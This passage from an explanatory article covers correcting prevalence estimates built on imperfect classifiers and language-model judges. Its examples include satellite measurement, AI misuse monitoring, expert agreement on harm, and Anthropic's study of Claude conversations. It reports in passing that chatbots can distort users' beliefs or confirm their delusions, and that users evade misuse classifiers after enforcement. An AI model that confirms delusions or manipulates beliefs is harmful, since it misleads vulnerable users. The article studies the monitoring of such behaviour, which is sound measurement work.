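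Fiedler explains the difference by showing that setting λ to 1/J turns the prediction-powered estimate into the Rogan–Gladen one. This makes the estimate right on average even when the checked records have a different prevalence, provided the error rates are the same. For a random sample, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is smaller. It approaches zero as the classifier gets worse, so a useless classifier doesn't harm the estimate, whereas 1/J grows without limit. In the misuse example, the most precise estimate uses a λ of about 0.08 and 1/J is 1.12, so Rogan–Gladen gives the flags more than thirteen times as much weight.

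Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept the human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons, about 40 to 50 votes per pair of models, and repeated this 1,000 times. At the 90 percent level, the best prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. They always contained the true rate because they covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

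The judges added little in either case. The usual formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide from 40 to 50 votes alone, which is no worse than the best corrected interval. J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, so Chen and colleagues could infer very little about people's choices from the judges' choices.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also found that none of seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat a human count with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For the estimate to beat the human count, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least about 85 percent on both, and more when the true rate is far from one half. In the misuse example, with 90 percent sensitivity and a random sample of checks, specificity would have to be above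 about 99.93 percent.

#### Reusing error rates across models

The formula is most tempting when a team wants to compare several models and measure the judge's error rates only once. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, including the biology questions mentioned earlier. The table shows estimates of how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. (All three are language models.)

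| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate checks | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

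In both subjects, correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. In biology, this happened because J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small J also multiplies any error in the assumed rates. Measuring the rates separately removed most of the bias but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. The prediction-powered estimate got the direction of the difference right in biology, but its interval did not contain the true value.

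The maths result is more worrying for anyone who plans to check whether the error rates match before sharing them. The two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, and the confidence interval for their difference included zero, so a team could reasonably have concluded that sharing was safe. It would then have reported that Gemma was clearly worse, when the two models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treating these numbers only as warning signs, because a small difference does not show that a shared correction is safe.

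A better judge would affect the comparison less, and all the judges in these studies are weaker than the best models now available. But the misuse classifier in the running example has a J of 0.89, far higher than any judge in Fiedler's table, and its corrected rate is still fragile. Dividing by a high J magnifies errors only slightly, but any error in the false positive rate subtracted beforehand still carries into the corrected rate.

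### Training the predictor so that its errors do less harm

Researchers can try to change a model's errors during training instead of correcting the estimate afterwards. One way to do this with satellite data is adversarial debiasing. In the earlier example, a model predicts too little forest near roads. Researchers train a second network to guess the number of roads from the model's errors. They then train the model to predict forest cover well while making the second network's guesses as poor as possible. If this works, the errors carry little information about roads, and a regression of predicted forest on roads is less biased.

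This method requires training images with true values for both forest cover and roads. Researchers must also know in advance which variable matters, since a model trained to have errors unrelated to roads may still have errors related to income. Training the model this way can also make its predictions less accurate overall.

Many researchers may use the same map of predicted wealth to evaluate different policies, and retraining the model for each of them would be impractical. The mapmaker can still correct the predictions' shrinkage towards the mean, which affects every study that uses predicted wealth as an outcome. If predictions rise by only 0.75 units on average for each one-unit rise in true wealth, dividing their distance from the average by 0.75 restores the scale. To estimate that number, the mapmaker needs some surveyed villages that were not used in training. The rescaling does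 not correct differential error, which caused most of the bias in Proctor and colleagues' data. It would also bias studies that use predicted wealth as an explanatory variable, where the shrunken predictions from a least-squares fit can give the right slope.

If a misuse classifier produces a score, the developer could raise the score needed for a flag. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity from 90 to 50 percent but raises specificity from 99 to 99.99 percent. The classifier would then flag 0.06 percent of conversations, and most of the flags would be correct. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give a misuse rate of 0.12 percent if the developer wrongly believed that specificity was 100 percent, and 0.08 percent if they believed it was 99.98 percent. Both are much closer to the true rate of 0.1 percent than the estimates from the original threshold.

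With the stricter threshold, the estimated rate depends more on getting sensitivity right. A developer who assumed a sensitivity of 50 percent when the classifier caught only 40 percent of misuse would report a rate about a fifth too low. Measuring sensitivity requires a collection of real misuse cases that includes the ones the classifier misses. The stricter threshold also misses half of the individual cases, so the developer might want a looser one for sending conversations to reviewers and the stricter one for estimating the rate.

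## Whether error rates carry over to new data

Researchers often have to correct labels from one place or month with records that people checked in another. An economist may have a wealth survey for Kenya but satellite images of Ethiopia, or a developer may have human-checked records only from an earlier month. They have to assume that something about the classifier is the same in both. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, describe two such assumptions and show that they are almost never true together, so researchers have to choose between them.

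### Two things that might stay the same

Outcome stability means that a given classifier output implies the same chance of a true case in both samples. In the running example, 8.3 percent of flagged conversations and 0.01 percent of unflagged ones are misuse. If those shares carry over to the next month, then

new prevalence = old precision × new flagged share + (1 − old NPV) × new unflagged share

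If the classifier gives a score instead of a flag, the researcher uses the checked sample to find the share of records at each score that were true cases, then averages those shares over the new records. This only works if every score in the new data also appears in the checked sample.

The Rogan–Gladen formula relies on measurement stability, the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the checked sample and the new one. The researcher applies the formula to the share of the new sample that was flagged, using the error rates from the checked sample. Those rates can be measured only if the checked sample contains both cases and non-cases.

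Both assumptions can be weakened so that they only need to hold within groups. For example, a developer could assume error rates are stable within each language, correct each language separately, and average the results, weighted by the new month's mix of languages.

Economists have mostly assumed outcome stability, often without saying so. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed articles in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured outcomes by satellite or similar means. Half of these articles explicitly trained a predictor in one sample, applied it to another, and compared average predictions between treated and untreated groups. Multiple imputation relies on the same assumption when the checked records come from another sample.

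### Why both assumptions rarely hold together

The proof is short if we write Bayes' rule in terms of odds, where the odds of misuse are the number of misuse conversations divided by the number of others. For any classifier output,

odds of misuse given the output = (chance of the output for misuse / chance of the output for other conversations) × overall odds of misuse

In the running example, a conversation involving misuse is 90 times as likely to be flagged as one that doesn't (0.90 / 0.01). The overall odds of misuse are 1 to 999, so the odds among flagged conversations are 90 to 999, a precision of 8.3 percent.

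If measurement stability holds, the ratio in brackets is the same in both months, so any change in the overall odds changes the odds on the left by the same factor. The only exceptions are odds of zero or infinity, where the records with that output are all non-cases or all cases. Outcome stability requires the odds to stay the same for every output. So if both months contain some misuse and some other conversations, the two assumptions can hold together only if prevalence is the same in both months or every output reveals the truth, which means the classifier is perfect.

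When misuse in the example doubles, the overall odds become 1 to 499 and precision rises to 15.3 percent. Dell and Rambachan point out that the same conflict is well known in research on algorithmic fairness. There, the two samples are two groups of people, and each assumption is one definition of treating the groups alike.

### What the wrong choice costs

Suppose misuse doubles to 0.2 percent of conversations while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The classifier now flags 11,780 conversations. A developer who uses last month's precision will count 8.26 percent of those, or 974, as misuse and add about 100 for misuse among the unflagged conversations. The developer will then report a misuse rate of 0.107 percent, a 7 percent increase, even though misuse has doubled.

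The general formula comes from multiplying two factors that appeared earlier. Each extra percentage point of misuse raises the flagged share by J points, where J is Youden's index. Each extra point of flagged conversations raises the developer's estimate by precision + NPV − 1. The product of these two factors equals ρ², the squared correlation between the imputed and reference labels in the checked sample, so

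reported rate = old rate + ρ² × (true new rate − old rate)

In the running example ρ² is only 0.073, and the developer sees about 7 percent of any change.

Now suppose outcome stability holds and the developer wrongly assumes measurement stability. The error goes the other way:

reported rate = old rate + (true new rate − old rate) / ρ²

Dividing by 0.073 exaggerates every change almost fourteenfold. The table shows both mistakes, starting from a misuse rate of 0.1 percent.

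| What stayed the same | New flagged share | True new rate | Rate if precision and NPV are carried over | Rate if sensitivity and specificity are carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.178% | 0.200% | 0.107% | 0.200% |
| Precision and NPV | 1.178% | 0.107% | 0.107% | 0.200% |
| Precision and NPV | 2.300% | 0.200% | 0.200% | 1.461% |

The first two rows have the same flagged share, so the flags can't tell the developer which row is true.

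The choice matters much less when the property is common and the classifier is good, as with the medical conversations, where ρ² is 0.83. If their share rose from 20 to 22 percent, the first mistake would give an estimate of 21.7 percent and the second 22.4 percent.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes the same trade-off for text classifiers and adds that the two methods fail in visibly different ways. Estimates that assume outcome stability are confined to a limited range. In the running example, they would never exceed 8.3 percent, even if the classifier flagged every conversation. Estimates that assume measurement stability can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent. In the same example, any flagged share below 1 percent would give a negative rate.

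A prediction-powered correction has the same problem if the checks are old. With the weight λ that minimized variance last month (about 0.08), it gives 0.107 percent, the same estimate as carrying over precision. With λ = 1 it gives 0.189 percent, and with λ = 1/J it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.2 percent. Under measurement stability, choosing λ to minimize variance therefore gives the least accurate of the three estimates, probably with a narrow confidence interval.

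### How satellite predictions behave in new places

Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, predicted 115 social and environmental variables from a single composite image of the Earth. On average, the predictions explained about half the variation in ground measurements. When they tested the predictions on a checkerboard of areas and moved the test areas further from the training areas, the median R² (the share of variation explained) fell from 0.44 to 0.22, according to Dell and Rambachan.

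Dell and Rambachan ran a similar test. They trained a model on 1,064 clusters of households from Kenya's 2022 survey to predict an index of living standards, which covers things such as housing and access to banking. They then measured how much of its advantage over guessing the average the model lost in other places. In other parts of Kenya it lost a modest amount. In Ethiopia it lost about 80 percent, and in the worst case it did worse than guessing the average. A model of forest cover in Uganda, trained on data from 2017 to 2020, became less accurate the further past 2020 they applied it, and lost more accuracy when they also applied it to another region.

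Newer models may transfer better, but most published accuracy figures can't show whether they do. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) reports an average R² of 0.66 for village wealth in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. The model had been trained further on other villages in the same countries, so this result is comparable to the Kenyan part of Dell and Rambachan's test, not the Ethiopian part.

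A fall in R² also doesn't show that either assumption has failed, let alone which one. R² depends on prevalence, so it can fall sharply even when measurement stability holds. The classifier in the running example has the same sensitivity and specificity when it labels medical conversations as when it labels misuse, but it explains 83 percent of the variation in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

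### The case for measurement stability

Rambachan and colleagues argue that researchers who use satellite data should usually assume measurement stability. Their main example is an experiment in Punjab, India, in which Jack and co-authors offered farmers in randomly chosen villages payments for not burning crop residue. A classifier used satellite images to estimate which fields had burned. Surveyors also visited some fields, but they couldn't time the visits to match each farmer's schedule, so they saw burning only if it happened shortly before they came. The share of burned fields in the spot checks therefore couldn't be used to estimate the share in the experiment, but a burned field should look the same from orbit in both.

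If measurement stability holds, the researcher can correct the estimated effect of the contracts by dividing it by J, as with any difference between two flagged shares. Gao (2026) does this calculation in the lecture notes *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, using numbers from an earlier draft of the study. The uncorrected effect was 7.9 percentage points and J was 0.53, so the corrected effect is about 15 points.

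The current draft uses a more efficient version of the method and estimates that the contracts reduced burning by 14 percentage points, compared with 7.5 from the usual approach. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 7.8 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. The experiment has no direct measurements of burning to show which estimate is closer to the truth. If the satellite score covers the whole season, some fields that surveyors recorded as unburned in the spot checks may also have burned before or after the window they could observe. This would make the classifier look less accurate than it is and the correction too large.

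The usual approach underestimates effects even when the checked records are a random sample of the same population before the experiment. A programme that works changes the prevalence in the treated group, which makes it a new population with a different precision. The estimated effect shrinks towards zero by different amounts in different groups of villages, which can reverse the sign of the average. Suppose a programme raises an outcome by 10 points in half the villages and lowers it by 6 in the other half, for an average of +2. If the predictions pick up 30 percent of the change in the first half and 90 percent in the second, the reported average is −1.2.

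*Causal Inference with Satellite Imagery* (Alsharif, Rambachan and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on real forest data with invented experiments. Its models were very accurate, ranking a forested square above an unforested one at least 97.9 percent of the time. In one test, set in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the true effect was zero. The paper applied a prediction-powered correction that pooled 250 checked squares from the experiment with 1,000 from elsewhere.

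| Forest cover in the outside sample | Average reported effect | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than in the experiment | about +4 points | 78% |
| The same | about 0 | 94% |
| Higher than in the experiment | about −3 points | 86% |

The correction worked only when prevalence was equal, as the proof predicts. The method based on measurement stability had almost no bias in any of the three cases. Its standard error was 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 for a prediction-powered correction that used only the 250 squares from the experiment. But Alsharif and colleagues generated data in which measurement stability held, so the simulations show how much error the wrong choice can introduce, but not which choice is right for real forests.

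The best test on real outcomes comes from an anti-poverty experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced payment cards with biometric checks. Administrative data record poverty in all 291 sub-districts. Rambachan and colleagues hid the outcomes for 155 of them and used satellite data instead, together with outcomes from the other 136 and from villages outside the study. For all three measures of poverty, their estimates had the same sign as the estimates from the full data and were similar in size. This is encouraging, but the estimates were imprecise enough that the test could have missed a fairly large disagreement. The estimated effect on the consumption measure, for example, was −5.3 points with a standard error of 4.4.

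### Does misuse produce the signal?

Dell and Rambachan recommend choosing between the assumptions based on which way causation runs. If the outcome produces the signal, as burning changes how a field reflects light, researchers should start by assuming measurement stability, because there is a physical reason to expect the same relationship elsewhere unless the sensor or the season changes. If the signal only predicts the outcome, they should start by assuming outcome stability. Their example is a poverty score built from mobile phone records, where the same score might plausibly mean the same expected consumption in two places.

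The test doesn't always give a clear answer. Rambachan and colleagues list mobile phone activity among the signals that poverty produces, while Dell and Rambachan use it as an example of the opposite. The difference is understandable because poverty affects how people use their phones, but so do many other things.

Text is harder still. Wu and Resnick distinguish two kinds of label for an online product review. The first is whether the reviewer recommends the product. That opinion existed before the text and shaped it, so measurement stability is the natural assumption. The second is whether other readers find the review helpful. They judge this from the text, so the text comes first. Even then, outcome stability doesn't necessarily follow, because many different texts can get the same score. If the mix of texts behind a score changes, the share of true cases among texts with that score can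 change too.

None of this work concerns misuse logs, but the test can be applied to them. If misuse means that the user intends harm, the intention comes first and shapes the conversation, which favours measurement stability. If misuse means that an expert reader would judge the conversation to break the rules, the text comes first, because the judgement is based on it. Most developers probably care about the user's intent but can only check the expert's judgement.

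Asking what could have changed since the last checks may be more useful. If more people start misusing the product in the same ways as before, while everyone else carries on as usual, the classifier will catch the same share of misuse and wrongly flag the same share of other conversations. Measurement stability then holds under either definition of misuse, and precision rises. Suppose instead that nearly all misuse and false flags come from conversations about computer security, and the subject becomes more popular with both well-meaning and malicious users. Flags and misuse then rise together, precision stays about the same, and outcome stability is closer to the truth. A safety team most wants to detect a surge in misuse, and for that measurement stability is the better starting point.

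The answer also depends on the classifier's inputs. A classifier that reads conversations uses evidence that the misuse produced. If a classifier instead relies on the age of the account or the country where it was opened, its inputs came before any misuse, which makes outcome stability more plausible.

### What changes in a safety log

In a safety log, both the conversations and the classifier can change, sometimes because of the measurement itself, whereas launching a satellite doesn't change how soil reflects light.

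A new model version is the most predictable change. In Fiedler's maths and biology tests, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded both models' maths answers about equally well, with a J of 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. On biology, its J was 0.18 and 0.53. A team that found the judge stable across models on maths would have been badly wrong to assume the same for biology. Replacing the model can cause the same problem in a safety log, because the model writes half of every conversation.

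A policy change alters what counts as a true case. If the developer decides to allow a kind of request that was previously prohibited, the old reference labels still follow the old definition, and neither stability assumption helps. Someone has to reread the previously checked conversations under the new policy, or at least those that the change might affect.

A changed classifier is easier to deal with, because the developer can measure the new classifier's error rates on conversations that people have already checked. Running the current classifier on the same set every month would also reveal unannounced changes, such as an update to a language model that another company provides. It wouldn't reveal a change in the users, because the conversations in the set stay the same.

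Users' reactions to enforcement are probably the most serious problem, because misuse can shift towards forms that the classifier misses, as deforestation did in Brazil. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the developer in the running example starts suspending accounts and the amount of misuse stays the same, but sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 percent. Flags fall from 10,890 to 10,440. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a misuse rate of 0.049 percent, and the developer wrongly reports that enforcement has halved misuse. Carrying over the old precision gives 0.096 percent, which is much closer to the truth, but only because this estimate hardly changes even when misuse does.

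Reviewing the flagged conversations wouldn't expose the mistake, because precision would fall from 8.3 to 4.3 percent, just as it would if misuse had really halved. The difference is in the unflagged conversations, where misuse cases have risen from 100 to 550. That is still only about one in 1,800 unflagged conversations, so a small random sample of them would probably contain none.

### Fresh checks, tests and bounds

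The most reliable solution is to check new records in every period. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of the content people see breaks a given policy. Each day, the system draws a random sample that favours risky and widely seen content, labels it with a language model, and weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. Before launch, the model's labels must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, Pinterest keeps estimating the model's sensitivity and false positive rate on random subsamples of each daily sample, so the error rates come from the same period and mix of content as the labels.

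Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. The one-tenth threshold is sensible. With a true rate of 0.1 percent and 90 percent sensitivity, the threshold is a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, where false flags and misses cancel out. Below it, the uncorrected rate is at most a tenth too low. But to know that the false positive rate is below 0.01 percent, reviewers would have to look at about 30,000 harmless items without finding a single false flag.

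When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest's staff initially suspect an error, because false positives inflate estimates of rare events. They relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often this procedure has identified a false jump.

#### Testing with the classifier's scores

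If new checks are impossible, a developer can sometimes test measurement stability with the new labels alone. If measurement is stable, scores are distributed as before among cases and among non-cases, and only the proportions of the two groups can change. Suppose the classifier in the running example sorts conversations into low, medium and high bands, and flags those in the medium or high band.

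| Score | Share of misuse | Share of other conversations | Share of log if misuse is 0.1% | Share of log if misuse is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 99% | 98.911% | 98.822% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.9% | 0.929% | 0.958% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 0.160% | 0.220% |

If misuse doubles, most of the new flags should be in the high band. But suppose the flagged share rises to 1.178 percent and all the new flags are in the medium band, which grows to 1.018 percent. The medium band then implies a misuse rate of 0.41 percent, and the high band implies 0.10 percent. These rates can't both be right, so the error rates must have changed. With only a yes-or-no flag, the test has almost no power, because any flagged share between 1 and 90 percent is consistent with some misuse rate.

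Passing the test is weak evidence that error rates carry over. If users avoid detection and sensitivity halves in both upper bands, the scores will look almost the same as if misuse had halved. The test also requires precise error rates for each band. Rambachan and colleagues applied a related test to the crop-burning data by comparing two ways of using the satellite score, which should agree if their assumptions hold. The two estimates were 14 and 19 points, and the test did not reject the assumptions (p = 0.19), but with standard errors of 8 and 10 points it had little chance of rejecting them. Outcome stability can't be tested this way because it concerns the true labels of the new records, which nobody has seen.

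#### Bounding the drift

The remaining option is partial identification, which means reporting the range of values that the data and stated assumptions allow. Rambachan and colleagues derive such ranges for treatment effects when the error rates may differ somewhat between samples. They also suggest reporting the smallest such difference that would overturn the conclusion.

Suppose the share flagged for misuse rises from 1.089 to 1.178 percent. The developer is confident that sensitivity is still 90 percent but less sure that specificity is still 99 percent. If specificity has moved by at most 0.05 percentage points up or down, the new misuse rate is between 0.14 and 0.26 percent, so misuse has risen from its original 0.1 percent. If specificity may have moved by 0.1 points, the range is 0.09 to 0.31 percent, and misuse may not have risen. The developer can conclude that misuse has risen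 only if it can rule out a fall in specificity of 0.089 points or more, to about 98.91 percent.

The developer still needs evidence for a particular limit. The best evidence is a series of past checks of how much specificity has changed from month to month, which would have to be precise enough to detect changes of less than a tenth of a point. Even a long, stable record is less reassuring just after a new model release or a wave of suspensions, when error rates are most likely to change.

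## What counts as the truth when experts disagree

All the corrections so far, including a fresh random check every month, move the estimate towards the reference labels. If another expert had labelled the reference cases differently, the corrected rate would be different too. Economists who measure wealth or forest cover rarely have this problem because, as Dell and Rambachan point out, nobody disputes what a consumption survey or a forest plot measures. There is no such agreed measurement for "misuse", "severe harm" or "manipulation". The meaning of these terms depends on a rubric (a written set of labelling rules) and on the people who apply it.

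Suppose one expert reads the whole log in the running example and finds 1,000 misuse conversations. A second expert agrees on all of these but is stricter about borderline requests, and also labels one in a thousand of the other conversations as misuse. That adds 999 cases, which almost doubles the misuse rate. A correction based on random checks would give about 0.1 percent with the first expert's labels and about 0.2 percent with the second's. With enough checks, neither confidence interval would contain the other expert's rate.

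Yet the two experts agree on 99.9 percent of the conversations. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is, because two readers who never flagged anything would always agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The two experts have a kappa of 0.67, so agreement can be "substantial" even when one expert's rate is twice the other's.

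### How well experts agree about harm

Much of the evidence comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to score 360 model-written replies on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they tolerated different amounts of risk and had different views on how directive a model should be. A more detailed rubric could make raters apply one of those views, but that wouldn't show the view was right.

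Other teams have reached much higher agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot conversations with VERA-MH, a rubric for suicide risk, and reached a reliability of about 0.77. Adding GPT-4o as another rater lowered it by only 0.01. This result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, since reliability also depends on how much the rated replies differ in quality, but it does show that experts can agree on a very sensitive subject.

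Even high agreement between raters doesn't show that a rubric measures the right thing. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria for replies to users with psychosis. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the raters were not clinicians, so the result mainly shows that people can apply the criteria consistently.

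Some published figures look better than they are because they are raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether counselling dialogues were harmful, and a language model agreed with them 78 to 87 percent of the time. But kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, because the sample came from unsafe categories and a model that called everything harmful would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. Experts who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). If the ratings were yes-or-no, 74 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.48 when each expert approved half the replies, but about zero when each approved 85 percent.

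### Ten incidents in the AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well the model classifies incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the model. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm, the risk tier under the EU's AI Act, and three other sets of categories.

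The reviewers' agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.56 on the EU risk tier and only 0.31 on harm severity. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which MIT used as the reference for testing eight language models. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the EU risk tier less often than chance would predict.

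MIT responded by revising the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. MIT tried each one separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five sets of categories.

But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and accuracy could have appeared to improve even if the prompts made no difference. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60 percent with every prompt. With any one prompt, it has a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight of the ten incidents right. If the results were independent, the best of six prompts would reach eight about two times in three. Results from similar prompts aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but still too high to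 ignore.

The comparison with the reviewers also unfairly favors the models, because MIT compared each model with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their mistakes are independent, and their consensus is always right. The reviewers will then agree with each other 68 percent of the time. A model that is right only 68 percent of the time would match this "human baseline" despite being clearly less accurate than either reviewer.

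Ten incidents are enough to reveal a serious problem, such as instructions that most models misread, but too few to choose between good models or to show that the labels are accurate. A model that got all ten right could still have a true accuracy as low as 69 percent, the lower end of the usual 95 percent interval. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. MIT's *Incident timeline* states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The pilot supports that statement, but agreement between two experts is a low standard for harm severity.

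### Anthropic's disempowerment rates

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They started with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. It gave "severe" ratings most often for "reality distortion potential", such as confirming a user's delusions. These made up 0.076 percent of all the original conversations, or about 1,140.

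To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched that person's rating exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. With only one labeller, nobody can tell how often a second person would have agreed with the first. The 50 conversations were in English, came from users who had submitted feedback, and included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe, so the 74 percent doesn't describe ordinary traffic. Accuracy there is probably higher because most conversations are plainly harmless.

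The 96 percent figure is reassuring about the scale as a whole but not about the severe rate, because moderate and severe are only one level apart. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, of which roughly 6,000 were probably moderate. If the labeller would have rated one in ten of those as severe, the severe rate would rise from 0.076 to about 0.12 percent.

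False positives could have an even larger effect. The 1,140 severe ratings are about 1 percent of the conversations that passed the screening, so a false positive rate of 1 percent at that stage could account for nearly all of them. A check of 50 conversations cannot rule this out, because even if the labeller had found no false "severe" ratings, the false positive rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

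Sharma and colleagues tested the screening on 5,000 conversations. It removed about 12 percent of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for any kind of disempowerment potential. Correcting for this would raise the rates by about an eighth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers least on the rarest categories. They estimate that users actually adopted distorted beliefs, rather than only being at risk of doing so, in 0.048 percent of conversations (95 percent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052). They had refined that classifier's instructions until its output matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples". For distorted value judgements, they found no positive examples to test on. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they searched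 a larger dataset. This is a fair argument that the false positive rate is low, but when cases are so rare, even a low rate could mean that most of the flags are wrong. They also call their estimates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to tell it. Missed cases do make the estimates too low, but false positives make them too high, and the narrow confidence interval accounts for neither.

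Checking a random sample of the main dataset would have answered most of these questions, but Anthropic's privacy rules prevented anyone from reading those conversations.

### Using several models in place of a reference label

Another approach is to accept that no one can observe the true label, and treat each expert's or model's label as an imperfect measurement of it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method, which estimates each observer's error rates from medical records even when nobody knows the patient's true condition.

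The method works because the pattern of agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose three models each label every conversation as misuse or not. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and their shares add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence of misuse and each model's sensitivity and specificity. Two models would provide only three numbers, too few to determine five unknowns.

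To write down the equations, we have to assume conditional independence. This means that once we know the true label, one model's answer tells us nothing more about another's. Let p be the prevalence, s₁, s₂ and s₃ the sensitivities and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the specificities. The share of conversations that the first two models flag and the third does not is then

p × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × c₃

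The other patterns have similar formulas. Each model must also flag true cases more often than non-cases, because otherwise the equations would fit equally well with "misuse" and "not misuse" swapped. To solve the equations, a computer starts with a guess such as the majority vote, estimates each model's error rates from it, uses those rates to update the probability that each conversation is misuse, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

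Under conditional independence, the truth is the only reason for two models' answers to be related:

covariance of two models' flags = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

Here J₁ and J₂ are the models' Youden indexes. The method therefore treats agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. If models also agree because they make the same mistakes, the method will overestimate their accuracy.

The table shows how large this error can be in the running example. Each of the three models has a true sensitivity of 90 percent and a true specificity of 99 percent, and the true misuse rate is 0.1 percent. The rows differ only in how many innocent conversations cause all three models to err together. All other errors are independent.

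| Innocent conversations that mislead all three | Estimated misuse rate | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 96% | 99.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.60% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 9,990 (every false positive) | 1.10% | 99% | 100% |

When the models' errors are independent, the method recovers the right answer without any human labels. But 1,000 shared false positives, a tenth of each model's total, double the estimate. In the last row, the estimated rate is eleven times the true rate, and the models appear almost perfect.

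### Models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes might be common to all of them.

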